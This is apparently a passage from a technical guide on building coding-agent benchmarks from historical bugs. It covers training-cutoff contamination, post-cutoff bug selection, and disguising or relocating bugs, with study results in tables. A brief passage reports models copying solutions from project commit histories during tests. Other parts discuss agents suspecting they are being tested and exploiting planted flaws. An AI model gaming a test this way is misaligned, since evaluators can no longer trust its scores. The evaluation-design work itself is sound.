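A builder could measure the effect of a version mismatch with two bugs, one that the model remembers and one from after its training cutoff. Each bug goes into both its pre-fix snapshot and a later version, and the builder records how often the agent suspects a planted flaw. With invented results, the comparison might look like this:

| Bug | Pre-fix snapshot | Later version | Difference |
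|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Remembered | 10% | 30% | 20 points |
| Too recent to remember | 8% | 12% | 4 points |

The recent bug shows how much suspicion forward-porting causes by itself, for example when the old lines don't fit the newer code. Subtracting its 4 points leaves 16 that memory may explain. A real experiment would need many bugs of each kind.

The builder would also compare how often the agent reports, ignores or exploits the flaw in each condition, to find out whether suspicion changes its behaviour. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) includes 10 sessions with misbehaviour among its 30 real comparison sessions, so that a judge of realism can't treat misbehaviour as a sign of a test. For reverted bugs, the comparison set should likewise include real sessions in which an agent came across an old bug that nobody had planted.

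## Using bugs too recent or too private for a model to have learned

A model can't recognise a bug it had no chance to learn about, such as one whose fix was published after the model's training cutoff or one in code that was never public. Recent bugs are freely available, but each new model makes some of them unusable. Private bugs stay usable for longer, but few builders have access to enough of them.

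### Selecting bugs by date

The basic rule accepts a bug only if its fix became public after the training cutoff. A stricter rule also requires the bug report to be newer than the cutoff, because a report can describe the bug in detail and even propose a fix, as Grosse's did for Django. The stricter rule matters most in tests of bug finding.

The faulty code itself can be much older than the cutoff, because nothing in an old copy of the file marks it as a mistake.

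*SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) has a public leaderboard of Python tasks, with new tasks added over time. It marks a result in red if it includes tasks from before the model's release. Using the release date instead of the training cutoff is cautious, since it also flags tasks from the months between the two.

With a recent bug, the pre-fix snapshot is almost the current version of the project, so the bug doesn't need to be forward-ported. The agent also won't encounter an old mistake that has come back without explanation. But the fix is still on the internet, so the builder has to block network access and remove later commits.

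### How many bugs a month of fixes yields

Silva, Saavedra and Monperrus (2024), in *GitBug-Java*, collected Java bugs that developers fixed between January and October 2023, which they believed was after the cutoff of every notable model at the time. They used *GitBug-Actions* (2023), a tool that runs the build and test instructions developers have already written for GitHub. Most of the material dropped out along the way:

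| Stage | Number |
|---|---:|
| Java projects that matched the search | 66,042 |
| Projects whose tests ran on the researchers' machine | 1,363 |
| Commits in those projects over the ten months | 51,276 |
| Commits whose test results suggested a bug fix | 508 |
| Fixes that changed source code | 348 |
| Fixes with a saved offline environment | 341 |
| Fixes with the same results in five offline runs | 228 |
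| Fixes kept after two people had read them | 199 |

The automatic steps took about 166 hours on a machine running 32 jobs at once. Each month yielded between 14 and 32 bugs, with a median of 18. However, 81 of the 199 bugs came from one project, the vehicle-tracking server Traccar, and another 29 came from jsoup. A limit of four bugs per project would have left 95, or between nine and ten a month.

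Python collections that rely on more automation are larger. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) introduced SWE-bench-Live, which has 1,319 tasks from 93 projects. The tasks come from issues opened between January 2024 and 20 April 2025, or about 84 tasks a month. An agent installs each project, using a package server that offers only library versions available at the time of the snapshot.

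Badertdinov and colleagues found working installation instructions for at least one task in 31% of their projects. Their leaderboard collection had 860 tasks by late June 2026 (Andriushchenko, 2026, *SWE-rebench leaderboard*). AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard* reports a batch of 110 tasks for March, April and part of May 2026, or 37 to 55 a month. As with SWE-bench, a builder would have to remove any feature requests from both Python collections.

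### How soon a new cutoff overtakes the bugs

GitBug-Java came out in February 2024. Later that year, Ramos and colleagues used it to test several models whose training cutoff they give as 2024, including Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2. Within a year of publication, its bugs could no longer be assumed to be too recent for new models to have learned.

More recent cutoffs are even closer together, with those of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 five and a half months apart. Bugs that developers fixed in between would be new to GPT-5.4, but GPT-5.6 could have learned them. To compare the two models, a builder needs bugs fixed after the later cutoff.

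A builder who plans to test future models therefore has to keep collecting. Zhang and colleagues planned monthly updates for this reason.

### New bugs in familiar projects

Selecting bugs by date ensures that a model has not seen the bug or its fix, but the model may still know the project. Many of GitBug-Java's projects, for example, were already in The Stack. Ramos and colleagues note that this familiarity may lead to better repairs, but they do not consider it a problem in itself.

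The effect may also be small. In SWE-bench-Live, 216 tasks come from eight projects that are also in SWE-bench. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 22.96% of these and 18.89% of the tasks from other projects, even though the SWE-bench projects have more than three times as much code on average. Zhang and colleagues say this supports the idea that agents have adapted too closely to SWE-bench's projects. But with so few tasks, a difference of four points would arise by chance about one time in five.

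### SWE-bench Pro and private code

A builder who also wants the project to be unfamiliar needs obscure or private code. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, tried several degrees of secrecy:

| Part | Tasks | Source | What is published |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 open-source projects | Tasks and results |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 other open-source projects | Nothing yet; kept for checking overfitting later |
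| Commercial | 276 | 18 private projects bought from startups | Results only |

The open-source projects all have the GPL or a similar licence, which requires anyone who distributes a modified version to share its source code on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expect this to discourage AI companies from training on the code, but outsiders cannot check whether it does. The projects aren't especially obscure, and the list in *SkillsVote* (2026) includes Ansible, a widely used tool for configuring servers. The list of bugs in the held-out part is secret, but the fixes for those bugs are still public.

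OpenAI recommended in February 2026 that other developers switch from SWE-bench Verified to SWE-bench Pro, because it had found less memorization in Pro. But the licences had not kept all the fixes out of training data. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) quotes OpenAI's April 2026 launch notes for GPT-5.5, which mention "evidence of memorization" on the public part of Pro. Anthropic reported in its notes for Claude Opus 4.7 that its own checks flagged some of the problems.

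Only the commercial part uses fixes that were never public. Private code is hard to get in quantity. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes a benchmark built on code licensed from companies. The best agent scored 38.8%, but the benchmark has only ten tasks, so each counts for a tenth of the score. When an agent uses a model through an online service, the model's provider receives any private code the agent reads, so the builder needs an agreement that the provider won't train on it.

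Another option is to write new tasks for public projects and keep the solutions private. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) did this with 100 change requests in 87 projects, and released only 24 of them. *SWE-at-Scale* describes a similar benchmark, DeepSWE, whose 113 reference solutions never became part of the original projects. A model has no published fix to remember in these tasks, but they are not historical bugs.

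### The audit of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro because many of its tasks were faulty. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the 731 public tasks. An automatic filter picked out 286 for closer review. Agents investigated these, with a researcher making the final decision, and found 200 to be broken (27.4% of the 731). Software engineers, five to a task, judged 249 to be broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates the overall share at about 30%.

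Two of the four main flaws were the ones OpenAI had already found in SWE-bench Verified: tests that require a particular implementation, and tests of behaviour that the description leaves out. The other two were tests that check so little that an incomplete solution passes, and descriptions that point to the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.

*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an audit of 100 tasks posted the day after OpenAI's original recommendation, gives examples. One task asks for a way to register on a forum without an email address, but its tests still supply one. In another, developers had mistakenly made the operator "is not one of" behave like "is one of", and the tests require this mistake, so a correct solution fails.

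These flaws are separate from memorization, so newer or more private bugs can have them too. A test that rejects a correct repair does so whether or not the model has seen the project.

Memory can still affect the score on a broken task. If the tests require a function name that the task doesn't state, a model that remembers the original fix has an advantage, as GPT-5.2 had with Django's `edit_only` parameter. The best score on the public part rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, at least ten percentage points of the 80.3% must come from them. Weak tests probably explain many of these passes, and memory may explain others.

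Some models also copied solutions from the projects' commit histories during the test, and the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro for that reason, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

### Why a lower score on new bugs does not measure memory

Zhang and colleagues found that the same agent, with the same settings, solved 43.20% of SWE-bench Verified and 19.25% of SWE-bench-Live. They suggest that agents may be overfitted to SWE-bench, but the tasks also differ. Engineers had removed unclear and unfair tasks from SWE-bench Verified, whereas SWE-bench-Live was built automatically. According to Deng and colleagues, 161 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified need changes to only one or two lines.

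The size of the fix greatly affects how often an agent succeeds. In SWE-bench-Live, the agent solved 48% of tasks whose fix changed fewer than five lines in one file, but under 10% of those whose fix changed at least three files or more than 100 lines. An agent that solved 48% of small tasks and 10% of large ones would score about 37% on a set with 70% small tasks and about 21% on a set with 30% small tasks, even if it remembered none of the fixes.

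The gap between public and private code in SWE-bench Pro is just as hard to interpret:

| Model | Public, main results | Public, with a $2 limit per task | Commercial |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 (high) | 41.8% | 25.9% | 15.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42.7% | 17.6% | 9.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | not given | 22.7% | 17.8% |

For GPT-5, the gap is 26 or 10 points, depending on which public score one uses. The task description also affects the score. GPT-5 fell from 25.9% to 8.4% when Deng and colleagues left out the detailed requirements and function names they had added to the public tasks.

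A fairer comparison uses tasks collected the same way and varies only their dates. In SWE-bench-Live, the agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed no clear trend in success rate across tasks dated from early 2024 to early 2025. The model came out in February 2025, so it could have learned the earliest fixes but not the latest. Any fixes it had learned did not noticeably raise its success rate.

Badertdinov and colleagues compared models' scores on tasks from January 2025 with their scores on tasks from March and April. The December 2024 version of DeepSeek-V3 is older than all of these tasks, yet its score rose from 19.1% to 21.9%, so scores can shift by a few points even when a model can't have memorized the fixes. GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, was the only model whose score dropped noticeably, from 31.1% to 26.7%. Memory of the January fixes could explain this drop, but so could a difference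 in the tasks.

Wu and colleagues compared success rates on all tasks with success rates on the tasks that BenchChecker labels clean, within each level of difficulty. For the ten leading systems on SWE-bench Verified, the relative drop was below 10% on tasks that would take an engineer up to an hour. On Multi-SWE-bench, the drop averaged about 20% on easy tasks and 40% on medium ones. A less famous benchmark is not necessarily safer, although the systems tested on Multi-SWE-bench also used older models.

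### Choosing 50 bugs for one model

Suppose a builder in early December 2026 wants 50 Java bugs to test GPT-5.6 Sol, whose cutoff is 16 February 2026. Starting with fixes from March leaves a two-week margin after the cutoff and nine full months of bugs.

GitBug-Java's figures give a rough idea of the supply. With at most four bugs from any project, it yielded 9.5 a month. The last column below assumes that 30% of the bugs turn out to have unfair tests or descriptions, as in SWE-bench Pro:

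| Full months since the cutoff | Bugs found | Usable bugs |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 19 | 13 |
| 6 | 57 | 40 |
| 9 | 86 | 60 |
| 12 | 114 | 80 |

Nine months should give about 60 usable bugs, so recent public bugs are the best choice here. The builder can drop about ten whose reports are older than the cutoff and run the rest through the screening protocol described earlier. If more than ten must be dropped, allowing more bugs per project or adding Python projects would supply replacements.

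For a model with a cutoff two months ago, the same search would yield about 13 bugs. Python could still supply enough, since two months at SWE-rebench's recent rate would give 74 to 110 tasks before any checks. Private code could be used instead if the project itself must be unfamiliar to the model. SWE-bench Pro got an average of 15 tasks from each startup, so 50 bugs would require code from about four companies, or more if some tasks prove faulty.

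The builder should save each working environment as soon as it is ready. Silva and colleagues lost seven candidates at this stage, some because a library had disappeared since they found the bug. The 50 bugs will also go out of date quickly. If the next model has a cutoff of 31 August 2026, only the bugs fixed from September to November, about 17 of the 50, will be new to it, and the builder will have to replace or disguise the rest.

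## Disguising a known bug or moving its pattern into other code

A builder can keep using a historical bug after its fix becomes public by making the bug harder to recognise. One way is to disguise it by changing the names, layout and wording around it without changing how the program behaves. The bug is still one that the developers made, but a model may still recognise it. The other way is to move its pattern by making the same kind of mistake in different code. The new bug has no published fix for a model to remember, but it is not a mistake that a developer actually made.

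### A disguise for the Django username bug

Here is the faulty class, followed by an invented disguise:

```python
# original
class ASCIIUsernameValidator(validators.RegexValidator):
    regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+$'

# disguised
class PlainHandleChecker(checks.PatternChecker):
    pattern = r'^(?:\w|[.@+-])+$'
```

Both patterns accept the same names, including one that ends in a line break, so the bug is still there. But the line no longer matches the text of Django's file, which makes it harder for a model to recall what should come next.

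The disguise is incomplete because it keeps Django's permitted punctuation. The natural repair is still `\Z`, as it should be, because the disguise is meant to stop a model from remembering the repair while still letting it work the repair out.

### The four levels of SchrodingerRepo

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) automated this kind of disguise for SWE-bench Verified. Their system, SchrodingerRepo, has four levels that a builder can use separately or together.

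At Level 1, one model reorders and paraphrases the bug report and drops incidental details. Another model checks that no essential information is missing, and an engineer reads the result.

Level 2 changes names and paths. The system collects the names the project gives its files, classes, functions and variables, and leaves names from Python itself and outside libraries unchanged. It splits each name into parts and replaces each part consistently. For example, Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`, and `Query` would then become `Ledger` in other names too.

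The files on disk keep their old names. A translator converts everything the agent reads into the new names, and converts the agent's commands back before they run, so the builder doesn't have to rename all of Django, which could easily break it. The current translator is for agents that type commands, and agents that use other tools, such as a code editor's, would need extra translation.

Level 3 reorders the functions, classes and methods within a file. Python reads a file from top to bottom, so some definitions have to come before others. The system works out these constraints and picks a random order that respects them.

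At Level 4, an agent rewrites the code that the reference fix would change, keeping its behaviour the same. The agent is instructed not to repair the bug.

A random seed controls these choices, so a builder can produce new versions for later runs. This is useful because a disguised copy that never changes could itself end up in training data.

To save computing time, Chen and colleagues applied Levels 3 and 4 only to the files or code that the reference fix changes. This could be a mistake in a test of bug finding, because a model that knows the project might notice that only one file has been altered and look for the bug there. Anyone building such a test should alter unrelated files too.

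### Checking that the bug survives

Levels 3 and 4 change the code itself, which could repair the bug or break something else. Chen and colleagues keep a new version only if the pass-to-pass tests still pass and the fail-to-pass tests still fail. Reviewers also inspected 100 random examples from each level and confirmed that they described the same task.

Test results alone could miss a second fault that the rewriting adds, if only the fail-to-pass tests would detect it. Those tests fail anyway, so the new version passes the check, and the agent has to repair two bugs when the report describes only one. A builder can catch this by adapting the reference fix to the rewritten code and confirming that every test then passes.

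### What the models recalled without a disguise

Chen and colleagues first tested what four models remembered about SWE-bench Verified. Each model started with a task's identification number and a small part of the bug report, but no code or tests. Human experts revealed more of the report in each round and compared the model's answers with the hidden solution. They looked for details that had not yet appeared in the prompt, and sorted the evidence into four categories:

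- no useful recall
- the affected file, or the name of something in the code
- the logic of the repair
- the text of the fix or the tests.

Every model showed clear evidence of leakage on more than 65% of the tasks. On more than 18% of the tasks, the models recalled content from the fix or the tests.

The 18% figure is better evidence of memorization, because the larger figure includes cases where a model may only have guessed the right file. Chen and colleagues did not run a control with bugs from after the models' training cutoffs. They also don't report repeating the experiment with disguised tasks, so it is unclear how much the disguise reduces recall.

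### Scores on the disguised tasks

The models then worked as agents on the original and disguised tasks. These are the shares they solved on all 500:

| Version | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 44.6% | 46.8% | 72.8% |
| Level 1: bug report rewritten | 44.6% | 46.8% | 70.8% |
| Level 2: names and paths changed | 37.2% | 40.4% | 66.8% |
| Level 3: definitions reordered | 43.0% | 43.4% | 72.0% |
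| Level 4: code near the fix rewritten | 43.4% | 44.6% | 70.0% |
| All four levels | 36.2% | 35.6% | 66.8% |

Chen and colleagues report drops of 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points with all four levels. The largest drop, from 56.7% to 42.3%, was for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which they tested only on the 300 tasks with the strongest evidence of leakage. On the full set, the drops ranged from 6.0 to 11.2 points.

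New names and paths had the largest effect of any single level. By themselves they lowered DeepSeek's score as much as all four levels together. Rewriting the report had almost no effect.

The agents also took more steps with the full disguise. GPT-5.4-mini averaged 20 steps per task instead of 11, and DeepSeek averaged 100 instead of 46. Over 80% of the extra steps went into exploring the project. In one Django task, an agent took 217 steps instead of 37 to reach the same repair.

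These results show that agents do better with the original names, but memory is only one possible reason. The original names also describe what the code does. `QuerySet` suggests a set of results from a database query, whereas `LedgerSuite` suggests accounting, so a developer who had never seen Django would probably also find the original easier to work with.

A separate experiment used 144 questions about how three projects work, with no bugs to repair. The full disguise still lowered GPT-5.4-mini's average score from 70.4 to 65.7, though DeepSeek's barely changed, from 73.0 to 72.4. Remembering fixes is therefore unlikely to explain the entire drop in scores that the disguise causes.

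The size of the drop may also depend on how long an agent works. In *SWE-at-Scale*, GPT-5.4-mini solved 69.6% of SWE-bench Verified with the same agent software, compared with 46.8% here. Chen and colleagues observed that DeepSeek, which explored much more, kept a larger share of its original success rate. An agent that stops after about 11 steps has little opportunity to learn how an unfamiliar project is organized.

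### How much the recent tasks prove

To test whether the disguise itself makes tasks harder, Chen and colleagues applied it to 110 SWE-rebench tasks that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 19 of the original tasks and 19 of the disguised ones (17.27% each). They conclude that the disguise removes familiar clues without making the tasks harder.

With so few solved tasks, the result is weak support for that conclusion. If the two runs were independent samples, the standard error of the difference would be

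√(2 × 0.173 × 0.827 / 110) ≈ 0.051.

This gives a 95% margin of about ten points in either direction, almost as large as the 11.2-point drop that the control is supposed to explain. The margin would be smaller if the model solved mostly the same tasks both times. If it gained three tasks and lost three, for example, the margin would be about four points. Chen and colleagues do not report how many tasks had different results between the two runs.

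The control could have missed an increase in difficulty caused by the disguise. GPT-5.4-mini's score on SWE-bench Verified fell by 24% in relative terms. The same fall on the control would have left it with 14 or 15 solved tasks instead of 19. If each task were an independent draw at that lower rate, the model would still solve 19 or more about one time in eight.

The model solved few of these tasks even without the disguise, so the ones it solved may have been easy enough that the names didn't matter. The control also used only one model.

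The step counts also give some support to the researchers' explanation. The disguise increased GPT-5.4-mini's steps by 76% on SWE-bench Verified but only by 8% on the recent tasks. If strange names only made code harder to read, they should have slowed the model on both sets. The two sets contain different projects, though, and names may matter more in a large one like Django.

A stronger control would apply the same disguise to recent bugs from the same projects and test several models. Subtracting the drop on recent bugs from the drop on old ones would give a better estimate of how much the models had relied on remembering the old bugs.

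### Rewritten versions of Defects4J

*Towards Reliable Evaluation of Neural Program Repair with Natural Robustness Testing* (2024) applied 18 rewriting rules to 220 Java bugs from Defects4J, producing 1,098 altered versions. The researchers ran each project's tests to confirm that every version passed and failed the same tests as the original.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Generalizability of LLMs in Automated Program Repair*, introduced Defects4J-Trans, which covers bugs whose repair lies within a single function. Their program renames variables, swaps one type of loop for another, and turns `switch` statements into series of `if` statements. It also inserts code that can never run and negates conditions twice. An invented example shows how odd this can look:

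```java
if (count > limit) { stop(); }          // original

if (false) { total = 0; }               // rewritten
if (!(!(size > maximum))) { stop(); }
```

Eleven models correctly repaired an average of 78 bugs before the rewriting and 40 after it. They often edited the inserted code or the double negations instead of the bug. The rewriting had made the tasks more confusing, so the drop doesn't measure how many fixes the models had memorized.

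De Koning's master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Metamorphic Testing for LLM-based Code Repair* (2025), used nine milder rules from a larger set that people in an earlier study had rated for naturalness. For example, the rules replace names with synonyms, turn `a > b` into `b < a`, and expand `i++` into `i += 1`. Metamorphic testing uses changes that should not affect the result, so a model that can repair a function should also be able to repair an equivalent one.

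De Koning, Asgari and colleagues developed the thesis into a study of seven models, *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair* (2026). Each model received every original and rewritten function ten times. An attempt succeeded if at least one of the model's suggested repairs passed all the tests.

A third study, *CausalRepair* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), tested DeepSeek-V3 alone and with repair tools on both Defects4J and Defects4J-Trans. The table shows some of the results from the three studies. The first four rows give the number of correct repairs and the last three give average success rates, so the counts can't be compared with the rates.

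| Rewriting | Model or tool | Original | Rewritten | Relative drop |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Defects4J-Trans | Average of eleven models | 78 | 40 | 49% |
| Defects4J-Trans | DeepSeek-V3 alone | 146 | 97 | 34% |
| Defects4J-Trans | DeepSeek-V3 with ReinFix | 236 | 200 | 15% |
| Defects4J-Trans | DeepSeek-V3 with CausalRepair | 313 | 289 | 8% |
| Delft rules | Llama 3.1 8B | 35.1% | 19.1% | 46% |
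| Delft rules | GPT-4o | 65.9% | 61.9% | 6% |
| Delft rules | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3% | 72.4% | 6% |

DeepSeek-V3 lost a third of its repairs when used alone, but only a twelfth with CausalRepair, which shows the model the statements that led to the failing test. So how much a model appears to depend on the original code can change with the other information it is given. *DynaFix* (2025) uses Defects4J-Trans to test sensitivity to how code is written, which is a safer interpretation of the drop than treating it as a measure of memory.

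A fixed disguise can end up in training data once it is published. Defects4J-Trans has been public since October 2024, which Wu and colleagues say is after DeepSeek-V3's training cutoff, but newer models may have learned the rewritten versions too.

### How the choice of bugs can create a drop

De Koning and colleagues counted only the bugs that a model had repaired at least once in ten attempts on the original code. This makes a drop likely even if the rewriting has no effect.

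If a model has a 5% chance of repairing each of many bugs on any attempt, it will repair about 40% of them at least once in ten attempts. Its average success rate on that 40% will be 12.5%, because the selection leaves out the bugs it failed to repair in all ten attempts. If the model then tries the selected bugs again with the code unchanged, its rate will fall back to 5%. StarCoder2's drop from 13.9% to 6.1% looks very similar.

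The effect is smaller for models with high success rates. De Koning's thesis also avoids this problem when it compares GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because it removes a bug only if a model always or never repaired it in both versions. All three models still did worse after the rewriting, so their drop on Defects4J is probably real.

On the newer bugs in GitBug-Java, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about as well after the rewriting as before. This may be because the models remember newer bugs less well, but the comparison covers only 17 bugs for GPT-4o and 37 for Claude. None of these fixes is newer than either model's training cutoff, so the models could have learned them too.

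De Koning and colleagues also compared the drops with how well four open models predicted the original files, a rough measure of familiarity. In the more familiar half of the files, the drops tended to be larger the more familiar the file was. The correlations were weak to moderate, from 0.17 to 0.40, and the strongest was not statistically significant. For three of the models, the drop grew again in the least familiar files.

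### A repair that the model could not explain

One bug in Commons Lang, known in Defects4J as Lang-43, gives more specific evidence of memory. A function that reads quoted text handles a doubled quotation mark incorrectly. It adds a quotation mark to the output but does not move forward in the input, so it reads the same mark again and again until the program runs out of memory. The developers added one line:

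```java
if (escapingOn && c[start] == QUOTE) {
    next(pos);      // added by the fix
```

Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests in seven of ten attempts on the original function and in none of the ten on the rewritten one. It gave the wrong main cause in all 20 attempts, but in six of those on the original, it also added the missing step in the right place without explaining why. On the rewritten function, it changed that part of the code only once.

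Memory of the original repair is a better explanation than the model copying the idea from elsewhere in the function, where `next(pos)` appears before another return. The rewritten version still had that example, under a slightly different name, but the model hardly ever followed it.

De Koning chose this bug for its large contrast, so it doesn't show how often such cases occur, but it does suggest a useful check. If a model makes the right change to the original code but cannot explain it, and no longer makes the change after a mild rewrite, the builder has good reason to think the model remembered the fix.

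### Turning a fix into a rule

A disguise leaves the bug where it was. To move its pattern instead, a builder reverses the fix and removes the details that tie it to one project. Suppose developers fixed a crash by adding the first line here:

```c
if (item == NULL) return;
print(item->name);
```

Reversing the fix deletes that line. The general rule is to find a check that exits a function early when a value is missing, and delete it. A program can apply this rule to any such check, whatever names the code uses.

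It is hard to choose how general to make the rule. If the rule requires the name `item` and a call to `print`, it will match hardly any other code. If it deletes every check for a missing value, many deletions will have no effect, because earlier code already guarantees that the value is there.

A 2017 technique called wild-caught mutants uses this general approach. Its rules for creating mutants come from changes that programmers made in real projects, instead of from a list that researchers thought up.

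FixReverter (2022) applies the idea to fuzzing. According to *In the Magma chamber*, it looks for three patterns common in fixes, all involving conditions, and undoes them. The code it changes may never have had a bug, since careful developers often write such checks from the start.

FixReverter can insert about 8,000 bugs into ten real programs, after its analysis of which code the program can reach rules out 71% of the candidate places. Five fuzzers together reached 24% of these bugs (about 1,900) and triggered 8% (about 640). For Magma's hand-ported bugs, the figures were 63% and 36%, but the comparison is rough because the programs and fuzzers differ. FixReverter offers far more bugs, but as with Magma, a builder should keep only those with an input that triggers them.

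### Training a model to make similar bugs

A trained model can replace the rules. *SWE-at-Scale* (October 2026) started with more than 134,000 fixes from four existing collections. It reversed them and removed changes that were incomplete or mainly affected comments, formatting or imports. It then confirmed that each remaining change could turn the faulty version into the fixed one and back. Balancing the types of bug and the projects, then inspecting the fixes manually, left 13,407 fixes from 688 Python projects. None of these projects is in SWE-bench Verified.

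They trained a nine-billion-parameter model on the reversed fixes in two ways. In the basic version, the model reads a correct file and writes a diff that introduces a bug. In SWE-at-Scale+, it instead describes the change in words, and a second model makes the edit. The descriptions look like ordinary editing instructions, so what the second model learned about typical bugs has little influence on the result.

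An automatic check keeps a bug if at least one test that used to pass now fails. A model then writes a bug report based on the code change, a failing test and its output.

With up to five attempts per task, the basic version produced a usable bug for 72.6% of the code snapshots, and SWE-at-Scale+ did so for 94.0%. The best general-purpose model that rewrote functions reached 72.2%. The trained model also produced fewer duplicates. In 200 attempts on each of 50 files, 88% of its usable bugs were distinct, compared with 62% for a general-purpose model instructed to insert bugs. Training on more projects made the bugs more varied even when the number of training examples stayed the same.

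The researchers compared the results with real tasks and other artificial ones. The table shows the share that four agents solved:

| Source of the tasks | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-5.4-mini | GLM-5.3-Flash | Qwen3.8-Flash |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SWE-bench Verified (real bugs and requests) | 91.8% | 69.6% | 94.0% | 97.0% |
| DeepSWE (new tasks by human experts) | 54.4% | 24.3% | 63.4% | 58.7% |
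| GPT-5.4-mini inserted a bug | 75.2% | 56.0% | 59.1% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini rewrote a function | 60.7% | 31.9% | 45.2% | 55.9% |
| An agent broke something while adding a feature | 58.6% | 37.9% | 62.1% | 62.1% |
| SWE-at-Scale | 48.5% | 31.7% | 42.2% | 44.4% |
| SWE-at-Scale+ | 33.2% | 16.8% | 35.3% | 37.0% |

Tasks from SWE-at-Scale+ were the hardest for every agent. The bugs may be more complex, since the damage covers about 19 lines on average, compared with 14 for fixes in SWE-bench Verified. But a task can also be hard because its report leaves something out, and the model that writes the report sees only one of the tests that the damage breaks. The researchers checked that tests failed and that the damage was not trivial, but they don't describe checking that each report covers everything the tests require.

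Engineers often chose these bugs over real ones, but the researchers tried the method only in Python. The method also loses bugs that a project's existing tests do not detect.

### What each approach costs

Odd names could make a model suspect a test, because few organisations would rename nearly everything in Django. A model that recognises Django under names like `LedgerSuite` has more reason for suspicion than one that finds an old bug in a normal copy. None of these studies measured whether disguises have this effect.

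The risk is greatest in tests of conduct. In a repair test, strange names matter mainly because they make the work harder.

Milder changes look more natural but hide less. If `total` is renamed `result`, the function still looks like ordinary code but also still resembles the original. The disguise must also cover release notes, version numbers and the project's history, or the agent can read the project's name there.

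Moving a pattern avoids strange names, but the builder still has to choose the right project. SWE-at-Scale put its test bugs into projects from SWE-bench Verified. A model that remembers the correct code of one of those projects, such as Django, could notice the inserted bug, just as it could notice a forward-ported one. A private or very recent project would be safer.

Moving a bug's pattern into other code also makes the bug less authentic. The moved bug has no original report or developer discussion. Nobody has judged it worth repairing, and a failing test alone doesn't show that a user would ever notice it. These gaps weaken any claim that a score predicts how an agent would handle a project's real bugs.

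The table compares the methods. The point drops refer to the three models that worked on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

| Method | What it hides | What authenticity it loses | How well it has been tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the bug report (SchrodingerRepo, Level 1) | Familiar wording | The user's own description | Three models, drops of 0 to 2.0 points |
| Change names and paths (Level 2) | Much of the project's identity and the bug's location | The developers' vocabulary, which also explains the code | Three models, drops of 6.0 to 7.4 points; full disguise checked on 110 recent tasks with one model |
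| Reorder definitions (Level 3) | The familiar layout of a file | The original order, but not the code | Three models, drops of 0.8 to 3.4 points |
| Rewrite the code near the fix (Level 4) | The exact faulty lines | The way the developers wrote them | Three models, drops of 1.2 to 2.8 points |
| Rewrite a function with mild rules (Delft) | Its exact text and some names | Some of the original style | Seven models, but the choice of bugs exaggerates some drops |
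| Rewrite a function with stronger rules (Defects4J-Trans) | More of its exact text | Natural-looking code | Eleven models in the original study; inserted code misled them |
| Apply a rule based on fixes (FixReverter) | The particular bug and its fix | The historical event, report and repair | Five fuzzers on ten programs; 24% of bugs reached and 8% triggered |
| Train a model on reversed fixes (SWE-at-Scale) | The particular bug and its fix | The historical event, report and repair | Four agents and three engineers, Python only |
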